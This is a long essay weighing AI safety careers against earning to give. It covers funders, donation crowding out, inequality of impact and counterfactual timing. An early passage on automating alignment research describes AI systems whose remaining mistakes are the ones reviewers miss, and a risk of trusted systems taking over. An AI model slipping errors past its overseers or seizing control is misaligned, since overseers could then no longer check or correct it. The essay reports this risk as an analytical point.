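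Humans still had to choose the tests. When a machine speeds up only part of a job, the remaining part limits the whole. Suppose AI does 80% of a research project 100 times as fast and humans do the other 20% at the old pace. The whole project then goes 4.8 times as fast. Doubling the AI's speed again raises this only to 4.9, whereas cutting the human part to 10% raises it to 9.2. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models this difference by treating research tasks as complements, so that doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another. In the model, more efficient AI supplies more labour for the tasks it can already do, while more capable AI shrinks the share that only humans can do.

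That model leaves out the compute that experiments need. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used yearly data on AI companies to estimate how well labour can replace compute. When they measured compute directly, σ was 2.58. When they instead measured how many experiments a company could run on models close to the size of the leading ones, σ was about zero. In the table above, a hundredfold increase in labour raises output 35-fold in the first case and not at all in the second. These data come from companies building AI, so they are an imperfect guide to safety research. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment needed only half an hour on one chip to test a method, but safety work that requires training leading models could run out of compute quickly.

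Checking the results may become the hardest part. The human-readable test scores made it easy to see whether the agents had succeeded. One version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), warns that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) explains why such research is risky to automate. Training pushes AI systems away from the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Systems built from the same data may also repeat one another's errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a result is correct. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that people must therefore choose between checking everything, which slows the work down, and trusting the systems, which risks giving them the power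 to take over.

More intelligent AI wouldn't necessarily remove these limits. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, argues that automated alignment research depends mainly on institutional capacity. It criticises plans that leave most of the work to a critical period of 6 to 12 months for assuming that progress will increase with AI's abilities.

For people choosing careers, experience will probably become more valuable and routine technical skill less so. Teichman's interviewees said senior engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later. They expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. *AI safety has 12 months left*, a 2026 forum post, suggests the scarcity of safety talent could end within 12 to 18 months. Hazem's student, who graduates in 2029, would be looking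 for a first job after that period has ended and near the middle of the interviewees' range. Counting a junior's first two years at 0.3 of a normal research year may therefore be too high, unless the student has learned to judge research as well as carry it out.

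## How much does a donor add, and is earning to give better than working in the field?

A student who expects routine technical skill to lose its value could earn to give, which means taking a well-paid job outside AI safety and donating much of the income. How much good that does depends on who already funds safety work and what those funders would do if the student gave nothing.

### Who pays for AI safety

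*AI safety funder bulletin*, a summer 2026 digest, gives rough figures for the main philanthropic funders' AI safety grants.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
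| Lightcone Commons | none | $20 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |

The 2026 column adds up to almost $1.8 billion, and Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of it. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The total includes some money twice, because these funders also give to one another. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is a guess at its spending on "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity and AI's effects on young people. Without that guess, the total is about $1.5 billion, close to Stein-Perlman's $1.6 billion.

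*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and field-building grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million. But a commitment can cover several years of work. Redwood Research, a technical safety group, will receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will receive $68 million over three. Some of the billion dollars for 2026 will therefore pay salaries in 2028.

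### What Anthropic's stock market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, at an offer price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its founders and many of its employees had promised to give away much of their stock, which now has a market price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) separates the different pools of money. The table lists them alongside a gift that Anthropic has already made.

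| Money | Value | When it can move | Who or what it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion at $83 a share | Up to a year after listing, with part released after about six months | Undecided |
| Employees' pledged shares and the company's match | about $76 billion at $95 a share | Mostly from spring 2027 | Employees choose |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | No timetable | Broad public benefit |
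| Anthropic's 2026 gifts to Public First Action | $40 million | Already given | Advocacy for AI safeguards |

Only the last row is money that anyone can spend today. The founders' pledge is not legally binding. Employees who have put shares into donor-advised funds (charitable accounts that pay out on the donor's recommendation) can leave them there indefinitely, because these funds have no minimum payout. The values also change daily with the share price. The second and third rows together were worth $156 billion at $95 a share, and $144 billion at the closing price on 23 November.

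Most of this money will probably go to causes other than AI safety. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that Anthropic plans to continue its safety research inside the company and wants the Public Benefit Fund for other giving, possibly including help for workers affected by AI. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, describes global health and animal welfare charities preparing for the same donors.

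Before the listing, Stein-Perlman guessed what share of Anthropic's stock would pay for good AI safety work: 17% of the founders' holdings, 14% of the staff's, and 3.5% of the outside investors'. At a $1.5 trillion valuation, this comes to about $110 billion. But Stein-Perlman assumed that staff own 24% of the company and have pledged 65% of that, which would be worth more than $230 billion, three times the $76 billion in the table. If the same fraction of that $76 billion goes to safety, the total drops to about $75 billion, which is still almost fifty years of giving at the 2026 rate.

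All these sums depend on AI companies staying valuable. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy as a whole. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) notes that Berger's projection assumes OpenAI lists its shares too. It also points out that the budgets of the groups that scrutinise AI companies now rise and fall with those companies' share prices.

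### What a gift displaces

Suppose a small donor pays for a project that a large funder would otherwise have paid for. The large funder keeps its money and can spend it on something else, so the small donor has in effect paid for that something else. This is crowding out, or funging. If the large funder would have filled the gap with probability f, then

value of the gift = (1 − f) × V + f × L

where V is the value of the money in the chosen project and L is its value in the large funder's last grant, meaning the one it would add if it had slightly more to spend.

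Suppose a donor gives $100,000 to a project that averts 3 microdooms per $1 million, twice Stein-Perlman's figure of 1.5 for extra money. Considered alone, the gift seems to avert 0.3 microdooms. If there is an 80% chance that Coefficient Giving would have funded the project anyway, and its last grant averts 1.5 microdooms per $1 million, the gift averts 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.18 microdooms, or 60% of the apparent value. Even if Coefficient Giving were certain to have funded the project, the gift would do as much good per dollar as that funder's last grant, so crowding out seldom makes a donation worthless.

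The gift averts less when the money it frees leaves the field or is saved for later. If Coefficient Giving saved that money to buy computing power later, at Stein-Perlman's figure of 0.4 microdooms per $1 million, the gift would avert about 0.09 microdooms. If the money went to malaria nets, the gift would avert only 0.06. Coefficient Giving could plausibly save the money, because it is shorter of grantmakers than of money. However, that shortage also lowers f, since a funder won't pay for a project it has no time to review.

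In global health, for example, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell in July from $175 million to $1 billion, about as much as GiveWell expected to grant all year. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, a forum post, notes that GiveWell has lowered its funding bar this year from eight times its benchmark to six. If GiveWell would have funded a donor's favourite programme anyway, the donor's money now pays for work at the new bar, which does a quarter less good per dollar than work at the old one. The post advises people who give thousands to carry on, because six times the benchmark is still excellent, and people who give millions to build up other organisations that could use next year's money. Its writer discloses running a fund of that kind.

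AI companies, like a large funder, can reduce how much a donor adds. *Assessing the impact of safety work* argues that donors may be paying for research that companies would have done anyway for commercial reasons, such as making their products more reliable. The argument applies much less to work that reduces the risk of catastrophe and has little commercial use.

### Where a small donor still adds most

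Projects with a low f do best under the formula, and the simplest way to find them is to look at what large funders avoid. Good Ventures is a private foundation, so it cannot pay for election campaigns and faces tight restrictions on lobbying. By early 2025 it had also stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on the welfare of digital minds, and several groups linked to the rationalist community, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' last AI safety dollar. At Stein-Perlman's rate, that is 3 to 7.5 microdooms per $1 million. Coefficient Giving was assessing its own recommendations, and its estimate predates most of the growth in other funders.

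Some groups also need money from people with no stake in AI. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions (*Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*). In practice it has been even stricter. METR may therefore be unable to use much of the new wealth from Anthropic, but it can accept gifts from donors outside the industry, such as a dentist. Groups that want to halt AI development would accept more of the Anthropic money, but Transformer doubts that the company's shareholders will offer them much.

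Small donors can also fund projects too new or too small for a large funder's staff to examine. Judging by the bulletin's figures, Coefficient Giving's average AI safety grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million. Manifund, a platform where individual grantmakers make their own decisions in public, made slightly more grants than Coefficient Giving with $6 million, or about $26,000 per grant. A few thousand dollars can cover much of a first experiment, and larger funders can then judge the result.

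Elections are the clearest case in which rich donors cannot fill a funding gap by themselves. US law lets one person give a candidate $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election, so a billionaire who has given $7,000 cannot replace the next donor. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reports more than $880,000 in political gifts from Anthropic employees by the end of March 2026. Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, who wrote state AI laws in New York and California, received the most. AI-related super PACs, which may raise unlimited sums, had put $25 million into similar races. But they cannot coordinate with the candidates they support, whereas a campaign can spend direct gifts on whatever it needs, including staff.

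Stein-Perlman estimates that gifts to well-chosen politicians and political committees are worth roughly five times as much as gifts to the best advocacy groups, but has not published a calculation. Only US citizens and permanent residents may make these political gifts, which are public and not tax-deductible. Support from an unpopular donor can also hurt a candidate.

### Research charities or advocacy groups?

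In 2026 some donors argued that money should move from research charities to groups that lobby. Under American tax law, gifts to a 501(c)(3) charity are deductible, but the charity can do only limited lobbying and may not support candidates. A 501(c)(4) group can lobby without limit, but gifts to it are not deductible.

The main evidence for moving toward advocacy is the difference in funding. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, while eleven large technology companies spent more than $105 million. Coefficient Giving gave Redwood Research $36.6 million and MATS nearly $40 million. Supporters of advocacy add that a new safety method protects nobody if companies don't use it, and that a law could require them to.

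A large donor can deduct most of a gift to a research charity but none of a gift to an advocacy group. Suppose a donor with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a research charity. The first 0.5% of income, or $25,000, earns no deduction, and the other $975,000 saves 35% in federal tax, or $341,250, so the gift costs the donor $658,750. An advocacy group would receive only $658,750 for the same personal cost, so it must do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to match the charity. For a donor whose gifts stay below the 0.5% floor, neither kind is deductible and the two cost the same.

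Giving to an advocacy group can cost Anthropic's employees more than it costs other donors, because the company matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving staff, and matching schemes seldom cover such groups. Without the match, an advocacy group would have to do about six times as much good per dollar as a group the match covers to be an equally good choice.

The comparison of budgets is weaker than it looks. Technology companies lobby about taxes, privacy and competition as well as AI. A claim that only three of Coefficient Giving's 158 listed grants in 2025 were for policy came from searching for the word "policy", and a commenter named several large grants that the search had missed. Michael Dickens objected to dividing groups by legal form, because charities such as Palisade and PauseAI US also do advocacy and are also short of money. Lobbying is hard to observe from outside,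 so a donor may struggle to tell good groups from bad. The $310,000 figure is for one group in 2025. Anthropic gave about 130 times as much, $40 million, to Public First Action in 2026, so f for mainstream advocacy has probably risen, but groups that oppose Anthropic remain as neglected as before. The value of V also depends on whether lobbying changes laws, which this evidence doesn't settle.

### Give now or invest?

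In December 2025, when an Anthropic listing was still a rumour, Jeff Kaufman considered drawing on his savings to give more that year. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Kaufman (2025) imagines a charity that will receive $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could split it evenly between the two years or give it all now. Giving the second $100,000 now would raise this year's budget by 9%, from $1.1 million to $1.2 million, while giving it next year would raise that year's budget by 1%. If returns are logarithmic, giving it now does almost nine times as much good as giving it next year.

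His other reason is that organisations take time to grow, so early money helps them use later money. Coefficient Giving agrees that "resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years". Pollard gives the example of GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone and has already raised money to build a supply chain for the phones it will need if donations surge.

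Kaufman warned that the plan might not work if Anthropic failed, the listing took years, or Anthropic's employees preferred other causes. The listing did not take years. However, the tenfold jump in his example is too large for the field as a whole, because big funders have already brought their spending forward. Stein-Perlman estimates that AI safety giving is growing about 1.6-fold a year, which makes a dollar given now worth 1.6 times a dollar given next year. The ratio is perhaps three if Anthropic's money pushes the field's budget to $5 billion in 2027. The advantage of giving now is still larger for a particular charity that expects a sudden rise in funding, and it shrinks once employees can sell their shares in the spring.

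Spending promised money before it arrives is risky. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, promised large grants to similar causes. The exchange then collapsed in a fraud, some people who had left jobs to start projects lost their funding, and bankruptcy lawyers reclaimed grants. Kaufman told Transformer that gifts of honestly earned Anthropic stock could not be reclaimed like this. But a fall in the share price could still leave charities unable to pay their staff.

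Stein-Perlman argues for investing because he expects AI companies to grow from about 4% of the world's wealth now to about 60% by the time superintelligence arrives. An average AI investment would then grow 15-fold as a share of world wealth. He thinks borrowing money, choosing better investments and paying no tax could raise this to 400-fold, though he calls that figure unstable. Commenters replied that borrowing raises the chance of losing everything, and that the hedge funds he cites could not sustain such returns with much more capital.

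The two cases conflict less than they seem to. Stein-Perlman rates extra money for nonprofits now above money saved for computing power, even after allowing for investment growth. The case for investing is that donors will have far more money than nonprofits can absorb. A founder with $10 billion therefore has to invest most of it for some years, while someone with $20,000 can give it all away today without running out of good projects to fund.

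*Contra MacAskill on saving money* disputes even the founder's case. MacAskill would have donors fund only the best opportunities now, which he puts at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and save the rest of their money for the period when AI improves rapidly. The paper replies that people learn to give well by giving and then checking the results, which takes years. It adds that there are bigger opportunities now, such as elections. Candidates and their supporters were expected to spend $20 billion on the 2026 races.

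### The donation that equals a job

Earning to give beats direct work when the donations avert more risk than the person's labour would have. The donation at which they are equal is

break-even donation per year = risk averted by the person's work per year ÷ risk averted per dollar given

The top line should count only work that nobody else would have done, and the donation is the amount beyond what the person would give from a nonprofit salary. Hazem's student averts about 0.12 microdooms a year after allowing for replacement. For an experienced researcher, the table uses 76% of Hazem's average of 0.8 microdooms a year. The 76% comes from the hard-to-fill senior post in the replaceability example, before subtracting the applicant's other options. The grantmaker's range is the earlier estimate for a post that would otherwise stay empty.

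| Job | Microdooms averted per year | Break-even donation | Break-even if extra money becomes half as useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior researcher | 0.12 | $80,000 | $160,000 |
| Experienced researcher | 0.6 | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| Grantmaker | 9 to 30 | $6 million to $20 million | $6 million to $20 million |

The last column matters because more money is coming into the field. Stein-Perlman thinks that doubling the field's annual giving would roughly halve the value of an extra dollar. A donor would then have to give about twice as much to match a researcher's work. The amount needed to match a grantmaker's work would stay the same, because that work consists of moving money and would lose value at the same rate.

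Employers' own answers give a rough check. In the replaceability example, which used Rethink Priorities' 2024 survey, a junior hire was worth $146,000 and a senior one about $1.1 million, before subtracting the value of the applicant's other options. If those sums cover three years of work, they come to about $49,000 and $370,000 a year, not far below the first two rows. The respondents answered before the 2026 surge, when a donation was harder to replace, so they would probably ask for more today. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* suggests asking an employer directly whether it would prefer the applicant or $30,000 a year.

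Whether a donor can give these amounts depends on their salary. In *A rapid response to Celeste re E2G*, Nottingham discusses a London technology worker who earns $55,000 to $200,000. Giving half of the top salary would match the junior researcher at today's rate but fall short at the later one. A third of $100,000 falls well short of both. Pay at leading AI companies is often in the high hundreds of thousands, according to Transformer, and half of $800,000 would match the experienced researcher. But a job that speeds up dangerous AI could undo the good the donations do, and 80,000 Hours advises against taking harmful jobs to donate.

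Kaufman earned $250,000 as a software engineer at Google and gave away half, enough to pay almost two nonprofit chief executives at the $65,000 salary that 80,000 Hours uses for comparison. In 2022 he left to work on detecting pandemics early, and he now expects to do more good through that work than through donations.

Nottingham thinks most people should no longer earn to give. Nottingham estimates that AI will take over the London worker's job within about two to six years, so she would donate at most $100,000 to $300,000 in total, just as billions arrive from Anthropic. A commenter replied that this assumes very rapid AI progress, and that her money could still pay for someone else's safety career. A short window also limits direct work, because someone who retrains may spend half of it as a beginner. Someone already well paid can give this month, before the new money arrives. Short timelines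 are therefore a stronger reason against earning to give for students who would need years to build up a high salary than for people who already have one.

Donors who choose well can give less and still match the junior researcher. If gifts that Good Ventures can't make are two to five times as good as its last dollar, $16,000 to $40,000 a year is enough, which many professionals can afford. Hazem set a far higher bar when comparing safety research with founding a company and giving away the profits, but that was for gifts to global health.

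80,000 Hours once heavily promoted earning to give, then spent years correcting the impression that it was the best choice for most people. According to *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours' research*, some readers overcorrected and decided that donations hardly mattered. A commenter on *The value of small donations from a longtermist perspective* worried that people who hear that donations hardly matter may neither donate nor change jobs. Earners may also lose interest in giving as they get used to the income, so 80,000 Hours suggests making a public pledge and having friends who also give.

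On these figures, direct work is much better than earning to give for grantmakers, for founders of organisations that nobody else would start, and for experienced researchers in posts that are hard to fill. Earning to give is better for someone who would be an average applicant for a junior post with many applicants and who can give $100,000 or more a year, or a smaller amount to neglected groups and candidates. A junior applicant should usually take the job if they are much better than the runner-up, or if their other options pay modestly and they are not good at spotting neglected projects.

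Anthropic employees who already own a lot of stock mostly don't have to choose between earning to give and working in the field. They can leave for a safety nonprofit and still donate the shares, losing only future pay and any stock they have yet to earn. Coefficient Giving is trying to recruit these employees to found new organisations.

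## How unequal is impact across people and projects?

The break-even donations above rest on the assumption that all experienced researchers are equally productive. Many people in the field believe that impact is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people or projects account for most of the total. If so, $400,000 a year is far more than a typical researcher's work is worth and far less than a top researcher's. Nobody has measured how heavy the tail is in AI safety, and different guesses lead to very different advice.

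### Three shapes with the same average

Suppose 350 people have together lowered the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, or 100,000 microdooms. The mean is about 286 microdooms per person however unequally they contributed, but the median depends on how their contributions are distributed.

In a normal distribution, many small influences add up and most people end up near the mean. In a lognormal distribution, the influences multiply, which stretches out the top end. A Pareto distribution has a heavier tail still:

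impact at percentile q = m ÷ (1 − q)^(1/α)

Here m is the smallest impact anyone has, and a lower α means a heavier tail. With m = 12.2 microdooms and α = 0.744, the median is 12.2 × 2^1.344 = 31 microdooms and the 90th percentile is 12.2 × 10^1.344 = 269.

| Shape | Median | 90th percentile | Mean | Share from top tenth | Share from bottom half | People above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
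| Normal (standard deviation 32% of the mean) | 286 | 402 | 286 | 16% | 37% | 175 |
| Lognormal (standard deviation of 1 in the logarithm) | 173 | 624 | 286 | 39% | 16% | 108 |
| Pareto | 31 | 269 | 286 | 85% | 3% | 33 |

In the Pareto case, someone who outperforms 90% of the field still has a below-average impact, because about 35 people avert some 2,400 microdooms each and raise the average. The typical person in the field has a ninth of the average impact.

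This result comes from the assumed shape, not from data. At α below 1, the mean of an unlimited Pareto curve is infinite, so the 286 is just the assumed total divided by the headcount. The Pareto curve that exactly fits the common description of this inequality, that 10% of the workers have 90% of the impact, has an α of 1.05, a median of 25 and a 90th percentile of only 118. The total is also a guess. Sempere's highest figure for what the whole community has achieved is 2 points, which would cut every microdoom figure in the table to a fifth.

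In the Norwegian data behind Hazem's discount for juniors, the bottom half accounts for 15% of research output, which is close to the lognormal row and far from the Pareto row. This is only a rough check, because the impact of that output could be much more unequal than the output itself.

### What the studies measure

*How much does performance differ between people?* (Daniel and Todd, 2021) informally reviews research on many occupations. Among scientists with long careers, the top 1% write about 4% of the papers and receive about 7% of the citations. At the other extreme, the top 1% of companies funded by the startup investor Y Combinator account for more than 80% of the total value.

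For ordinary jobs such as cook or mail carrier, the review puts the top 1%'s share of output at 3% to 3.7%. That looks too high by about a factor of two. By the review's figures, a cook at the 99th percentile produces 1.7 times as much as the median cook, which implies a share of about 1.9%.

Daniel and Todd recommend asking how heavy a tail is, instead of whether it is heavy. A commenter on *How much does performance differ between people?* illustrated this using only lognormal distributions. When the variance of the logarithm rises from 0.01 to 0.1 to 1, the top 1%'s share of the total rises from about 1% to 2% to 9%.

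Citations are more unequal across papers than across people, because a career averages over many papers. *Whose fairness?* (2026) examined 692 papers on AI bias, a field close to AI safety, and found a median of 9 citations and a mean of 93.5. That tenfold gap resembles the Pareto row. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) used the h-index, the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. The median was about 10 in all five subfields, and few researchers reached 50. The h-index hides the largest successes, because if a researcher's index is below 50, a paper with 5,000 citations raises it no more than a paper with 50.

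Neither measure shows how much risk anyone removed. A method that makes chatbots more useful may speed up dangerous development and still attract thousands of citations, while a confidential security fix may attract none. Citations also depend on the size of a subfield and on which papers are already famous. *Visibility Is Not Disruption*, a 2026 University of Hong Kong study of AI papers, therefore measures attention separately from whether a paper redirects later research.

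Much safety work doesn't appear in citation indexes. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 45% of alumni reported a LessWrong post, the most common kind of publication. Scoring papers directly for relevance to existential risk is also difficult. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* left out such a score because AI models judged relevance poorly and human judgements were sometimes contradictory.

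Experts can instead compare projects by their effects. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to rate nine grants about four years after the funder made them. Many gave most of the value to a single grant and considered several others nearly worthless. One rater gave 71% of the value to a grant for research at Oxford on the global politics of AI, and 21% to the second-highest grant.

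These ratings are the closest thing to direct evidence of a heavy tail in AI safety, but they are opinions from a small group of Sempere's friends and colleagues. The raters evaluated grants both by comparing them in pairs and by building a tree of comparisons, and the two methods often gave 90% ranges that did not overlap for the same person and grant. The group mostly agreed after an hour of discussion, but Sempere considers this only weak evidence of accuracy because social pressure could have produced the agreement.

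### Heavy tails without large differences in ability

Small advantages grow when success requires many steps. If a project has ten steps and fails when any of them fails, someone who gets each step right 90% of the time completes it 35% of the time. That is about three times the 11% completion rate of someone who gets each step right 80% of the time.

Luck can multiply in the same way. *Talent vs Luck* (Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda, 2018) simulated the careers of 1,000 people who all start with 10 units of success. An unlucky event halves a person's success, and a lucky event doubles it with a probability equal to their talent. Talent is normally distributed with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. After 40 simulated years, the top 20 people held 44% of all the success. The most successful person had a talent of 0.61 and finished with 2,560 units, while the most talented, at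 0.89, finished with less than one unit.

The simulation shows that luck can create a heavy tail, but its rules make this almost inevitable. A lucky event multiplies success by an average of 1.89 for the most talented person and 1.61 for the most successful one, so talent gives only a small advantage at each opportunity. Researchers who can choose better projects or recover from bad luck may have a larger advantage.

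Markets can also turn small differences in quality into large differences in reward. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that a few star researchers at leading AI companies earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues. Suppose a company can run only ten large experiments. A star would learn something useful from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. If other very good researchers would learn the same two things, hiring more of them wouldn't replace the star. At a company with almost a billion users, even that small advantage is worth a great deal of money. The pay gap therefore doesn't show that the star is ten times as good, and Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure researcher quality.

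Teamwork makes individual records harder to interpret. *What holds AI safety together?* analyzed 200 papers and found that 95.6% of the institutions belonged to one connected network of co-authors. A researcher who joins a strong team may share credit for several of its successes, even if someone else in the same position would have contributed as much.

### How much inequality can anyone predict?

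Lottery results are extremely unequal, even though every ticket is worth the same before the draw. Similarly, differences in impact between people or projects can guide employers and donors only as far as they can predict them when choosing.

The best data come from Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), who studied 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years. They modelled a paper's citations after ten years as

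citations = Q × p

where Q is the scientist's ability to turn a project into a widely cited paper and p is the luck of the project. On a logarithmic scale, luck has a variance of 0.93 and ability 0.21, so luck accounts for 82% of the variation between single papers. It matters less over a career, because good and bad luck partly cancel. A scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between.

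Daniel and Todd used this model to calculate how unequal each factor is. The top 1% of scientists by total citations receive 7.2% of all citations, but the top 1% by ability would receive only 3.1% if everyone wrote the same number of papers. An employer who could measure ability perfectly would therefore get about three times the average citations per paper by hiring from the top 1%, and about twice the average by hiring from the top 10%. In the Pareto case above, someone with perfect knowledge of the results would get 8.5 times the average by choosing the top 10%.

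Estimating someone's Q takes about 20 of their papers, and few applicants for junior safety jobs have written that many. Ability also probably varies more among applicants than among the physicists, who had been through decades of selection. Some of what looks like ability could be luck. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) shows that a model in which scientists cite random papers, and copy some of those papers' citations, could reproduce the finding that the same people repeatedly write successful papers.

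Other evidence suggests that real differences are partly visible early. Daniel and Todd cite a study of competitors in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in which each extra point was associated with 4.5% more citations later, so ten extra points would correspond to about 55% more. In the forum discussion of Daniel and Todd's review, a commenter described a Canadian programme that rates inventions. 55% of the inventions with the highest rating succeeded commercially, compared with none of those with the lowest. Another commenter noted that the raters could pick out the top 2% but could hardly distinguish among the inventions just below them.

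### Hiring, long shots and choosing a career

An employer hiring for difficult, independent work should therefore spend more on finding and testing candidates than one hiring for routine work, though the benefit is easy to exaggerate. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) suggests that moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th in a field such as research could multiply expected output several times. But in the physics data, a scientist at the 90th percentile has only 1.5 times the career citations of one at the 80th, and 1.2 times the ability.

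Grantmakers have to judge projects whose payoffs may be rarer still. Suppose each long shot has a 2% chance of averting 100 microdooms and otherwise achieves nothing, while a safe grant of the same size always averts one. The long shots are twice as good on average, but a grantmaker who funds ten of them has an 82% chance of achieving nothing. With 50 grants that chance is 36%, and with 200 it is 2%. A more skilled grantmaker, whose long shots succeed twice as often, would still have a 66% chance of achieving nothing with ten grants. A short record is therefore weak evidence of a grantmaker's judgement, and a donor who demands regular successes will push grantmakers toward the safe grants.

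Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, searched for public results from 23 grants at least two years after the fund made them. Eleven grants, accounting for 41% of the money, had done as well as expected or better. For six, there was too little information to judge. Grantees with prior experience in the work they proposed did noticeably better, so some of the variation was predictable.

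Sempere thought the fund might have been taking about the right amount of risk. The success rate can't show whether he was right, because the value of a portfolio of long shots depends mainly on how large its few successes are. One success was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, but it is unknown whether the viewers became researchers or donors. Sempere's later work on funding thresholds suggests that the fund's value could differ 100-fold between years, so even a year's grants may be too small a sample to judge by.

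Someone choosing a career faces a similar bet but can stop early. Suppose a graduate has a 10% chance of becoming a researcher who averts 5 microdooms a year and a 90% chance of averting only 0.1, for an average of 0.59. If the graduate could instead donate $200,000 a year, that would avert 0.3 microdooms at Stein-Perlman's rate, so research is the better lifelong commitment on average. Trying research and switching to donations if it goes badly is better still, averaging 0.77 microdooms a year after the trial.

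That assumes the trial reveals which kind of researcher the graduate is. Luck largely determines how well individual papers do, so one failed project is weak evidence of ability, and feedback from experienced colleagues may be more useful than the result. A newcomer also shouldn't expect to match the field's mean of 286 microdooms, which is average rather than marginal impact.

### The case against over-selecting

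Even if a few people matter most, whether a fellowship should admit only the most promising applicants depends on what is scarce. Suppose it could rank applicants perfectly by ability, and ability varied as much as it does among the physicists. The top fifth of applicants would produce 35% of the expected citations, and the top tenth 21%. Admitting only the top tenth instead of the top fifth would raise the average fellow's expected citations by a fifth but cut the total by two-fifths. That makes sense only if mentors can't supervise more people.

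With the Pareto distribution and perfect foresight, turning away the second tenth would lose only 6% of the top fifth's impact. The case for very strict selection therefore requires both a very heavy tail and an accurate way to predict who will be in it. The Center for AI Safety's models of training programmes, which give more able participants more weight, depend on similar assumptions.

Selection in practice also misses people. Someone in the discussion of Daniel and Todd's review suspected that exceptionally innovative people often look weak by conventional measures. Programmes that favour applicants with early successes may be rewarding luck, and the advantages they give those applicants then make their later records look better. Pluchino and colleagues warn against giving excessive resources to people who were simply luckier.

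Selecting for one skill can leave a field short of others. *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* argues that most programmes choose people for research ability, and that their graduates find it easier to show employers that they care about the mission. This leaves fewer candidates for advocacy and running organisations. A star researcher's output may depend on people in those roles, as well as on colleagues who check results and build tools. Even if the bottom 90% of the field were credited with only 15% of its impact, losing them could reduce the total by far more than 15%.

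Funding somebody slightly below the best may also lose very little impact. Another commenter on Daniel and Todd pointed out that the best researcher may get 1,000 more citations than the next best, but the next best researcher's work is probably not much worse, and the best researcher can build on it.

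## Would the same results have come anyway?

If the best researcher on a problem had chosen another career, somebody else would usually have solved it later, so most research changes when a result arrives and only occasionally whether it does. Nick Bostrom made this point in the last chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's summary of that chapter, early answers to many questions in mathematics and philosophy are worth little, because nothing depends on when they are found and later people or machines will be better equipped to find them. Timing matters more in AI safety, because an answer that arrives after a catastrophe is too late to prevent it.

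Hazem guesses that 30% of a student's research would not have happened otherwise, but this doesn't account for timing. One student might find a method ten years before anyone else would have, and another only a week before. Someone else would eventually have found both methods, but only the first student's work is likely to have made a difference.

### What a speed-up is worth

Suppose that a safety method arrives at date A if a team works on it, and at a later date, A + Δ, if the team doesn't. Developers need the method at date T, when they first build an AI system dangerous enough to require it. If T comes before A, the method is too late either way. If T comes after A + Δ, the method is ready either way. The team makes a difference only if T falls in the gap:

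impact = R × P(A < T ≤ A + Δ)

Here R is the reduction in risk from having the method in time. If T is equally likely to fall at any point in a period of W years that includes the whole gap, the probability that it falls in the gap is Δ ÷ W. A three-month speed-up therefore has a 0.25 ÷ 5 = 5% chance of mattering over a five-year period. If the method would remove one percentage point of risk, the team has averted 0.05 percentage points, or 500 microdooms.

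The need may be much more likely to arise in some years than in others. If half the probability falls in one of the five years and the rest is spread evenly over the other four, a three-month gap has a 12.5% chance of mattering in that year and about a 3% chance in any other.

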